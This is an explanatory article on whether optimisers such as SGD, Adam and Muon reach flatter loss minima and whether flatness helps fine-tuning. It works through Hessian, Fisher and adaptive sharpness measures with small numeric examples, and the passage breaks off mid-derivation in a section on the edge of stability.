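# Optimisers, Flat Minima and Fine-Tuning: Whether the Training Method Determines Flatness, and Whether Flatness Helps Transfer

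## What are flat minima, optimisers and fine-tuning?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its error on some data is low. Many settings of the weights give the same low error. If the weights shift a little, the error stays low at a flat minimum but rises much more at a sharp one. For nearly thirty years, researchers have argued about whether flat minima make better networks and which training methods lead to them.

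People who build large models first pretrain a network on a very large general dataset, then fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Two networks of the same design can reach the same pretraining loss (the error score that training drives down) by different training methods, yet one may fine-tune better. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found this in language models with 60 million weights. At equal pretraining loss, networks pretrained with SAM, which takes its gradient at a nearby point where the loss is slightly higher, lost less general ability during fine-tuning than networks pretrained with AdamW, the standard choice. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, saw something similar on artificial text, where accuracy on later tasks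 kept rising after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. Both groups proposed flatness as the explanation.

### Loss, curvature and the Hessian

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, it is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that come next. The gradient is a list of how steeply the loss changes as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. At a minimum, the gradient is zero and no small move lowers the loss.

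A network with a single weight w can illustrate curvature. Let its loss be ½hw², where h is a fixed positive number. The gradient is hw, so the minimum is at w = 0, where the loss is zero whatever the value of h. The curvature is the second derivative, h. If the weight moves from 0 to 0.1, the loss rises to 0.005 when h = 1 and to 0.05 when h = 10, so the two minima have the same loss but different curvature.

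With more than one weight, curvature depends on direction. If the loss is ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), moving away from the minimum along w₂ raises the loss ten times as much as moving the same distance along w₁. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of all the second derivatives, are the curvatures along its main directions (here 1 and 10). A real network has millions of directions, and their curvatures can be reduced to one number in several ways. The resulting measures do not always agree, partly because a minimum's flatness can be changed without changing the function the network computes, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proves.

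Some people call flat minima "shallow", but "flat" is clearer. "Shallow" suggests that the valley floor is high, which would mean a high loss. In the example above, the valley with h = 1 is exactly as deep as the valley with h = 10, only wider. Machine-learning papers also use "shallow" for networks with few layers.

### What an optimiser does to the gradient

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. It has separate settings: the learning rate η, which scales each step; the schedule, which changes η during training; the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each gradient estimate; and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. A setting can matter more than the rule. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) ranked SGD, Adam and Muon by flatness on a small image task, and the order reversed when a falling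 learning rate replaced a constant one.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, write these three optimisers in a common notation, where W is one weight matrix and G is its gradient. The simplest is SGD, stochastic gradient descent:

W ← W − ηG

SGD rescales nothing. A weight whose gradient is ten times larger moves ten times further. Adam is different:

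W ← W − η M̂ / (√V̂ + ε)

Here M̂ is a running average of recent gradients, V̂ is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division runs entry by entry, so Adam rescales each weight separately, and weights with large and small gradients end up taking steps of similar size. AdamW, the variant behind most language models, also multiplies W by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the matrix as a whole:

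W ← W − η PQᵀ, where M = PΣQᵀ

M is again a running average of gradients. The singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ splits it into directions, and Σ holds the strength, or singular value, of each. Muon discards Σ, which sets every nonzero singular value to one. In practice, Muon approximates PQᵀ with a few rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which takes less computation than the full decomposition. Muon needs a matrix, so practitioners usually pair it with Adam for parameters that are not matrices or that behave differently, such as biases and embeddings (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*).

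Suppose SGD, Adam and Muon each take their first step from a gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose singular values are 4 and 2. SGD's step is proportional to that matrix. Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0, so its step loses one of the two directions. Muon gets a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are both 1.

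Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that if the loss were a simple bowl, the optimiser would only affect how fast training reached the bottom. But a neural network's loss has many minima, so the optimiser can also affect which one training reaches. An optimiser's tendency to reach certain solutions among many with equal loss is called implicit bias.

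Qu and colleagues proved that two optimisers can reach different solutions to the same toy problem, which is to find a matrix W with Wx = y. They compared Muon with sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount. When the weights start at zero and the steps shrink suitably, sign descent converges to the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible, and Muon converges to the one whose largest singular value is as small as possible. For x = (1, 2) and y = 3, those solutions are (1, 1) and (0.6, 1.2). Both fit exactly, and they are equally flat because the squared error of a linear function has the same curvature everywhere. So proving that two optimisers reach different solutions does not prove that the solutions differ in flatness.

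### Fine-tuning, and three things "transfer" can mean

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. Watts and colleagues pretrained their 60-million-weight models on up to 192 billion tokens of text and fine-tuned them on at most 10 million. This is why people usually think of fine-tuning as a small change to the pretrained weights.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it, so that W = W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall thin matrix and A is a short wide one. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8 (the width of B and the height of A), LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins at the pretrained network. Linear probing freezes the whole network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, which are the network's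 internal outputs.

The word "transfer" covers at least three outcomes of these procedures:

- New-task learning: how low the loss, or how high the accuracy, gets on the new task after fine-tuning.
- Retention: how much of the old ability survives. Researchers usually check the pretraining loss again after fine-tuning, or rerun general benchmarks, and call the damage forgetting.
- Frozen-feature quality: how well a linear probe does on a network that has not changed at all.

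Papers do not always distinguish between how well frozen features transfer and how well a model performs after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues report that features learned with Muon transfer better than features learned with Adam. They tested image networks with linear classifiers on frozen features, and language models with full fine-tuning.

There is also a trade-off between learning and retention. A very low learning rate in fine-tuning preserves old abilities because the model learns almost nothing, so comparing methods at one setting can mislead. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning of a small GPT-2 model at the learning rate that was best for learning. But when they tried many learning rates, they could match every LoRA result with a fully fine-tuned model that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.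 Methods are therefore compared by their learning-forgetting frontier, the best combinations of learning and retention that any tested setting achieves.

The case for flatness differs between retention, new-task learning and linear probing. Fine-tuning moves the weights, and the flatter the pretraining loss is along that path, the less it rises, so flatness directly helps retention. New-task learning depends on the new task's loss, and the curvature of the pretraining loss does not determine the shape of the new task's loss. Linear probing leaves the pretrained weights fixed, so flatness could help there only if flat solutions also tend to contain more useful features, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

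### Where the idea came from

In the classic paper *Flat Minima* (1997), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued for flat minima on the basis of description length, because the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, and so in fewer bits, than those at a sharp one. In the one-weight example, suppose that a loss of up to 0.005 is tolerable. With h = 1, any w within 0.1 of zero qualifies. With h = 10, w must lie within about 0.03 of zero, and specifying it takes about 1.7 more bits. A network that takes fewer bits to describe is simpler, so it should overfit less, that is, learn fewer accidents of its training data.

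Their algorithm searched for such regions directly, and they tested it on very small problems. One had 200 noisy training points and a lowest achievable error rate of 9.27%. On test data, ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that minimum, while ten networks trained with flat minimum search were within 0.25 points of it.

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues applied the idea to the larger networks of the 2010s. They trained six networks on image and speech data until the loss stopped improving, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was high either way. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points, and the large-batch minima were sharper by one to two orders of magnitude on a measure based on the highest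 loss in a small box around the final weights. They attributed the difference to noise, arguing that small batches give rougher estimates of the gradient, which knock the weights out of narrow valleys.

The main comparison behind this result used Adam on both sides and varied the batch size, so it is not evidence that optimisers differ in flatness, though it is often cited that way. The link between flatness and test accuracy was also looser than the headline result suggests. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images to the training data, large-batch training overtook small-batch training on two of four image networks and came within about 1.5 points on the others, but its minima stayed sharp.

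Both works concern the gap between performance on training data and performance on unseen data of the same kind. Fine-tuning raises a different question. The usual intuition about the gap, which Čović and colleagues restate, is that the test loss is a slightly displaced copy of the training loss, so the weights stay fixed while the loss surface moves. In fine-tuning, the pretraining loss surface stays fixed and the weights move. With one weight, a displacement of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 or 0.05 in either case. In a real network, the gradients of the new task determine how far and in which direction the weights move, and there is no particular reason for that path to resemble a random displacement. Liu, Xie and colleagues add that language-model pretraining typically leaves little gap, since the training text is so vast that the loss on it is close to the loss on fresh text. If flatness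 helps these models adapt, it probably does so for a different reason than the one Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had in mind.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

Some optimisers may end up in flatter regions than others, and networks pretrained into flatter regions may adapt better to new tasks. These are separate claims that people often confuse, and either can be true while the other is false.

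Even if Muon reliably ended in flatter regions than Adam, any advantage its networks had in transfer might come from something else. Ruan and colleagues attribute the advantage to features that spread information over more directions, and flatness plays no part in their account. Even if SGD, Adam and Muon all ended in equally flat regions, flatness could still help transfer, because the choice of optimiser is only one way to get it. Watts and colleagues kept AdamW and either raised its peak learning rate or shortened the final stretch of training in which the learning rate falls. Earlier work connects both changes with lower curvature. Each gave a better learning-forgetting frontier, even in cases where it made the pretraining loss slightly worse.

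## How is flatness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Researchers can measure flatness by the loss's curvature in the steepest direction or by the sum of its curvatures in all directions. They can look at the curvature at the final weights or at the loss some distance away, and that distance can be absolute or relative to the size of each weight. Changing the measure can change which of two networks ranks as flatter.

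### Curvature at a point, loss at a distance

The two most common measures are computed from the Hessian H. The largest eigenvalue, λmax(H), is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights. At minimum A, one direction has curvature 10 and the others have curvature 0. At minimum B, every direction has curvature 1. The largest eigenvalue is 10 at A and 1 at B, while the trace is 10 at A and 1,000 at B. A is therefore ten times sharper than B by largest eigenvalue but a hundred times flatter by trace. The measures disagree because the largest eigenvalue reflects how much a small step in the worst direction raises the loss, while the trace reflects the average effect of a small random step. Yao, Gholami and colleagues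 (2019) warn in *PyHessian* that the top eigenvalues of a network with millions of weights may reveal little about the loss surface as a whole, so their software also estimates the trace and the full distribution of eigenvalues.

Other measures skip curvature and ask how much the loss L rises when the weights w move by some perturbation δ:

Worst-case sharpness = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

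Average-case sharpness = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ

At a minimum, and for a small radius ρ, these reduce to the Hessian measures. Worst-case sharpness is approximately ½ρ²λmax(H), and average-case sharpness is approximately ½ρ²tr(H).

The approximation breaks down at larger radii, where the loss is no longer bowl-shaped. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization* (2026) computes both the trace and the top eigenvalue at small and finite radii, because the two versions can differ substantially in how well they explain generalisation, meaning performance on unseen data. The approximation also breaks down away from a minimum, where the gradient is not zero. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show that the gradient drops out of average-case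 sharpness because pushes in opposite directions cancel. The gradient dominates worst-case sharpness at small radii, so for a network whose training stopped early, worst-case sharpness may mostly measure how steep the slope still is.

Measured sharpness also depends on how much data is used at a time. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute worst-case sharpness on groups of 256 examples and then average, following earlier work that found sharpness on small groups more predictive of test error. Each group has its own worst direction, so this average is at least as high as the worst case for the whole dataset. Two papers that use different group sizes can therefore correctly report different sharpness values for the same network.

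### Curvature in the direction the weights move

Fine-tuning moves the weights in one particular direction, and the curvature in other directions has no bearing on the damage. Directional sharpness is the curvature along a chosen direction u:

κ(u; H) = uᵀHu / ‖u‖²

Watts and colleagues approximate the rise in pretraining loss from fine-tuning as ½‖Δ‖²κ(Δ; H), where Δ is the total change in the weights and κ(Δ; H) is the curvature in the direction of Δ. The loss ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) from the previous section has a largest eigenvalue of 10, which is the curvature along w₂. If fine-tuning moves only w₁, the curvature is 1, so the pretraining loss rises a tenth as much as it would for an equally long move along w₂.

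Directional sharpness comes closest to measuring what people want to know about forgetting, but it is the hardest measure to use in advance. It depends on both the pretrained network and a particular fine-tuning run, because Δ is known only after fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues add that people who pretrain a model usually do not know the later task. Low curvature at the starting point also does not guarantee little forgetting if fine-tuning moves the weights beyond the region where the loss is roughly quadratic.

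Effective sharpness, λmax(PH), adjusts the curvature for the optimiser using P, the matrix that turns a gradient into an update. For SGD, P is the identity, so effective and ordinary sharpness are equal. For Adam, P is diagonal and divides each gradient entry by its own √V̂ + ε. For Muon, Čović and colleagues derived a P that mixes the entries within each weight matrix. To compute it, they stored the weights before and after an update and took a singular value decomposition of every layer's momentum.

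Effective sharpness helps show whether an optimiser's steps are stable at a given point. It depends on the optimiser's recent gradients as well as the weights, so the same network has different values under Adam and Muon. It cannot be used to determine which of two trained networks lies in a flatter region.

### Measuring curvature without writing down the Hessian

The Hessian H of a network with 60 million weights has 3.6 million billion entries, so researchers compute its product with a vector v instead of forming the whole matrix. They take the gradient g, compute the number gᵀv, and differentiate it with respect to the weights, which gives Hv. According to Yao and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as one ordinary backpropagation, the backward pass that computes a gradient.

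Power iteration uses such products to find the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative away from a minimum. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by H, rescales it to length one and repeats. With curvatures 1 and 10, the vector (1, 1) becomes proportional to (1, 10) and then to (1, 100). After these two rounds, the curvature along the vector is 9.999.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of H by drawing a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 and computing vᵀHv. The diagonal entries of H always count in full, because (±1)² = 1, and the contributions of the off-diagonal entries average to zero. For the 2×2 matrix of ones, whose trace is 2, v = (1, 1) gives 4 and v = (1, −1) gives 0, so the average is correct but a single draw can be far off.

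*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) applies both methods to language models. It uses the same data batches for every model and every probe, so that differences between models do not come from the data. It also reports the trace divided by the number of weights, which is the mean curvature. The fast attention code in common use does not support differentiating twice, so the measurement has to run on a plainer version.

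The other measures need only first derivatives, or none. For average-case sharpness, researchers add noise to the weights and recompute the loss. For worst-case sharpness, they search for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 gradient steps are usually enough.

Even so, power iteration takes a lot of compute for large models because it repeats the Hessian-vector product many times. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) calls direct measurement of the largest eigenvalue prohibitive for large language models and proposes "critical sharpness", which takes fewer than ten forward passes once the update direction is known. It reproduces the familiar rise of sharpness during training. A relative version measures the curvature of one loss while the model trains on another, which suits the move from pretraining to fine-tuning.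 The drawback of critical sharpness is that it depends on a particular update direction.

For one family of image networks, part of the trace needs no estimate at all. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, consider convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. In their networks, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling (averaging each filter's output over the whole image) and then into a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. For a single image, the trace over that last layer's weights is exactly

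tr(H) = (Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ)) · ‖φ̄‖²

where ŷⱼ is the predicted probability of class j and φ̄ is the average patch of input that the filters see. The purpose is to compare networks that differ only slightly, where the noise in Hutchinson's estimates could hide the difference. The formula leaves out every earlier layer. A second version weights each filter's contribution by the filter's squared length, to guard against the rescaling problem below.

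### The Fisher trace and the Bartlett identity

The Fisher trace replaces second derivatives with gradients. Take a model that gives probability p(y|x) to output y for input x. Draw y from the model's own predictions, compute the gradient of log p(y|x), square its length, and average over many draws:

Fisher trace = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖², with y drawn from p(·|x)

The link to the Hessian comes from the Bartlett identity. The probabilities of all outputs sum to one whatever the weights are, so the second derivatives of that sum are zero. The second derivative of a single probability is

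∇²p = p · (∇² log p + ∇ log p ∇ log pᵀ)

Summing over all outputs y therefore gives

E[∇ log p ∇ log pᵀ] = −E[∇² log p], with y drawn from p

The left side is the Fisher matrix. The right side is the Hessian of the loss −log p, averaged over outputs sampled from the model. The Hessian of the training loss averages the same quantity over the outputs in the data. If the model's probabilities match those in the data, the two averages are equal, so the Fisher trace equals the Hessian trace. Liu and colleagues relied on this equality once their models' predictions were close to the true probabilities. They sampled 10,000 contexts and drew 50 tokens for each.

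When the fit is imperfect, a remainder separates the two. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give a general form of it. For a softmax output it is

H = F + E[Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ∇²fₖ]

where F is the Fisher matrix, fₖ is the network's raw score for output k, pₖ is the model's probability and qₖ is the frequency in the data. The remainder shrinks as the fit improves, so the Fisher trace is least trustworthy early in training and for models too small for their data.

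It may not vanish even for a well-trained model. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that a labelled training set gives each input one fixed answer. Matching that answer exactly requires a probability of 1, which a softmax reaches only with infinitely large weights. Training text is similar, since a long passage usually occurs only once, with one continuation. So for real models the equality is an approximation.

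A more avoidable error is to compute the Fisher with the real labels instead of labels drawn from the model. Many papers call the result the "empirical Fisher", and some just call it the Fisher. Suppose a classifier has two classes and one weight, the log-odds of the correct class, and gives that class a probability of 0.9. The Hessian and the true Fisher trace are both 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the real label, the squared gradient is 0.1² = 0.01, a ninth of the true value. Kunstner and colleagues stress that the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix and need not capture curvature. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (*On the interplay between noise and curvature*, 2019) trace the limitations of some earlier work to confusion between the Fisher matrix, the Hessian and the covariance of the gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but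 quadruples the gradient covariance, so the two cannot be proportional in general.

The Fisher trace has become a practical choice for larger models because it takes little compute. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used it in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* to measure flatness in fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models.

### One function, many sharpnesses

All the measures so far share a weakness that no gain in precision will cure. The smallest network that has it multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, it has the loss

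L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both lie on it, and both networks compute exactly the same function, since each multiplies its input by 1. The Hessian of this loss is

H = [ b², 2ab − 1 ; 2ab − 1, a² ]

with a semicolon between the rows. On the curve, 2ab − 1 = 1, so the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0 and one eigenvalue must be zero. It belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the other one is a² + b². That gives 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The second network is fifty times sharper than the first and makes identical predictions on every possible input.

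*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* makes this argument for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing all the weights out of it by α leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the Hessian. Any minimum whose Hessian is not zero can be rescaled this way to make the largest eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so looking at the whole spectrum does not solve the problem.

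Worst-case sharpness fails in a slightly different way. If one layer's weights are so small that zero lies within the radius ρ, the worst perturbation sets them all to zero and the network's output no longer depends on its input. In the two-weight network, a radius of 0.1 around (10, 0.1) includes the point (10, 0), where the loss is 0.5.

The size of the region that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used to define a flat minimum doesn't distinguish these minima either. The points with a loss below some small tolerance form a strip around the whole curve ab = 1, which is infinitely long, and the strip has infinite area. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves the corresponding result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The region around every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers has infinite volume, so all these minima are equally flat by this definition.

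The argument proves that equivalent sharp minima exist, but not that training reaches them, so it is compatible with an observed correlation between flatness and test accuracy. It does rule out flatness, measured this way, as a complete explanation of test accuracy.

The objection also loses some of its force for fine-tuning, because the weights move. Suppose a new task needs ab = 2, and SGD takes one step on it with a learning rate of 0.001. The product ab rises to 1.002 from (1, 1) and to 1.1 from (10, 0.1). The difference in sharpness therefore has a real effect at a fixed learning rate: the sharper network forgets much more, though it also learns much more. But both losses depend only on ab, so the two networks have the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, and a smaller learning rate at the sharper point gives the same result. A difference in sharpness that comes purely from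 scale can therefore affect the results when a study fine-tunes at one learning rate, and the effect can disappear when it tries many.

### Scaling the perturbation by the weights

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed adaptive sharpness as a remedy. It is the worst-case loss rise with a different limit on the perturbation, which divides each entry of δ by the size of its weight:

Adaptive sharpness = max over ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

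A weight of 10 can now move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the two-weight network, such a perturbation changes a to a(1 + s) and b to b(1 + t), where s and t are limited in size. On the curve, the product becomes (1 + s)(1 + t), which does not depend on a or b, so the loss rises by the same amount at every point.

The Hessian version multiplies each entry of H by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. On the curve this gives

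[ a²b², ab ; ab, a²b² ] = [ 1, 1 ; 1, 1 ]

whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0, at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1) alike. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that for small radii, worst-case and average-case adaptive sharpness come down to the largest eigenvalue and the trace of this weight-scaled Hessian. The cost is about the same as without scaling.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
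| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case loss rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.500 |
| Average loss rise, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Directional sharpness, moving only a | 1 | 0.01 |
| Directional sharpness, moving only b | 1 | 100 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the weight-scaled Hessian | 2 | 2 |

The directional rows show that rescaling does not make a network sharper in every direction. If fine-tuning changed only a, the loss would be a hundred times flatter at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1).

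Kwon and colleagues proved that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any rescaling of this kind that leaves the loss alone. They also tested it on networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Its rank correlation with the gap between training and test performance was 0.64, compared with 0.17 for sharpness without the scaling. The scaling can work weight by weight or filter by filter. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, need different treatment because shifting them in a ReLU network can also leave the loss unchanged, and dividing by their size does not correct for a shift.

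Scale matters most in comparisons between optimisers. Two runs of SGD with similar settings probably leave their layers in a similar balance, but SGD and Adam may not. In the two-weight network, SGD with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, because both squares change at the same rate. Starting from (2, 0.1), it reaches the curve at about (2.06, 0.49), where the largest eigenvalue is 4.46. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam from the previous section, moves both weights by the same amount and so keeps a − b constant. From the same start, it ends at about (2.33, 0.43), where the largest eigenvalue is 5.61. By raw sharpness, the minimum found by sign descent is about a quarter sharper, but the two networks compute the same function and both have a weight-scaled sharpness of 2.

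### What scaling does not fix

Rescaling single weights is one way to change a network's weights without changing its function, but transformers, the architecture behind current language models, allow a larger family of such changes. An attention layer scores how relevant one token is to another using the product of two weight matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves that product unchanged. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out that adaptive sharpness accounts for simple rescaling but not for the rest of this family.

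A small example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the score is g₁h₁ + g₂h₂ and the loss is ½(score − 1)². The score is 1 when g and h are both (1, 0), and it is still 1 when both are rotated by 45 degrees to about (0.71, 0.71). The ordinary largest eigenvalue is 2 in both cases, but the correction changes it to 1 in the second case and leaves it at 2 in the first.

This may be part of why adaptive sharpness has done worse on transformers than on the networks it was first tested on. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. da Silva and colleagues propose "geodesic sharpness", which treats all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point and measures perturbations along the shortest paths in the resulting space. On large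 vision transformers and language models, it correlated more strongly with generalisation than the earlier measures did. But it corrects only for symmetries that someone has identified and built in, and the problem extends beyond symmetries. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that a smooth change of variables can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp.

Some sharpness measures also depend on how confident the network is. Once a classifier gets every training example right, making its output weights larger pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing its decisions. The cross-entropy loss then flattens, and adaptive sharpness falls towards zero. In a one-weight classifier, raising the score of the correct class from 2 to 10 cuts the weight-scaled curvature from 0.42 to 0.005. The formula of Taleghani and colleagues has the same dependence. With ten classes,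 its first factor is 0.9 for a network that is guessing and about 0.02 for one that is 99 per cent sure. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute sharpness after dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of output scale.

Čović and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and Muon and found that, even with adaptive sharpness, the runs formed separate clusters by optimiser, and Muon's lower sharpness did not come with a correspondingly smaller gap between training and validation accuracy. They took this as evidence that adaptive sharpness still depends on how the weights are arranged. That reading assumes that some correct measure of flatness would by itself account for the gap. If flatness is one influence among several, the clusters could equally well be real differences in flatness that had little effect on the gap.

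## How do the learning rate and gradient noise limit sharpness?

A training method can lead to a flat region in two ways. Its learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve before the steps start to overshoot. Random differences between training batches also make each gradient a noisy estimate, and this noise slowly moves the weights along a valley towards its flatter parts. People usually choose the settings that control both effects for other reasons, such as speed.

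### When the curvature is too high for the learning rate

The one-weight loss ½hw² shows the limit exactly. Its gradient is hw, so one step of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

Every step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh. If h is between 0 and 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1, and each step brings the weight closer to the minimum. If h is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than before.

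With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the sharpness limit is 2/η = 20. When the curvature h is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so a weight that starts at 1 moves to −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. When h is 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it moves to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. After ten steps it is about 58, and the loss is more than 3,000 times its starting value.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains why the same limit applies when there are many weights. On a bowl-shaped loss, the weights move independently along each of the Hessian's main directions, so training diverges if the curvature in any one direction exceeds 2/η, however flat the others are. Researchers studying learning rates therefore usually define sharpness as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

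A learning rate thus rules out some minima. In the two-weight network from the previous section, gradient descent with η = 0.1 can settle at (1, 1), where the curvature a² + b² is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is 100.01.

Training near a minimum that is too sharp for the learning rate does not always diverge, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. For example, gradient descent with η = 0.1 can start at (a, b) = (5, 0.21), next to a minimum with curvature 25. The product ab then oscillates around 1 with growing swings, and the loss rises from 0.001 to about 8.4 in twelve steps. But the swings shrink a, and a few steps later the weights settle near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is only 12.8. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar "catapult" effect in neural networks that start too sharp for their learning rate.

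### Sharpness rises until it reaches the limit

Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness usually rises close to the limit of 2/η, so the limit matters in practice. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set and so has no gradient noise. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, to classify 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. At a very small learning rate of 2/600, its sharpness rose almost throughout training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening.

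With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose to the limit of 200. The weights then swung along the steepest direction by growing amounts, as they would in a bowl, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it in many kinds of image network and in a transformer trained on text.

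In VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to follow the gradient smoothly. Staying below the limit throughout training would have needed a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. The same network trained in 329 steps with a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5. The larger learning rate therefore kept the sharpness to less than a hundredth of the value it reached with small steps.

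In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately rose again and stopped only at the new edge of stability, 300. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down, since nothing else changed.

The limit is a better guide to the highest sharpness that training can sustain than to the exact value it will reach. Weight decay of strength γ adds γ to the curvature, so the predicted limit becomes 2/η − γ. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) tested this on a small network with η and γ both set to 0.02. The predicted limit was 99.98, but the sharpness levelled off near 80. The loss began to fluctuate when the sharpness levelled off, so training had reached its edge of stability at a lower sharpness than the formula gives.

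In the two-weight example, the final curvature of 12.8 was also well below 20. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such gaps are common in matrix factorisation, the family of problems that includes this example. They constructed a simple function for which training provably ends with sharpness just below 2/η, as it does in many real networks.

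Some networks do not sharpen much. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wide networks, shallow networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, sharpness typically dropped at the end of training as the predictions became more confident. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that progressive sharpening happens only when sharpness starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate leaves room for it to rise.

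### Why training does not blow up

The two-weight network also shows why overshooting can make the loss surface flatter. Suppose a is large and b swings by δ to either side of 1/a, the value at which the loss is zero. The error ab − 1 is then aδ. The gradient with respect to a is this error times b, which comes to

aδ(1/a + δ) = δ + aδ²

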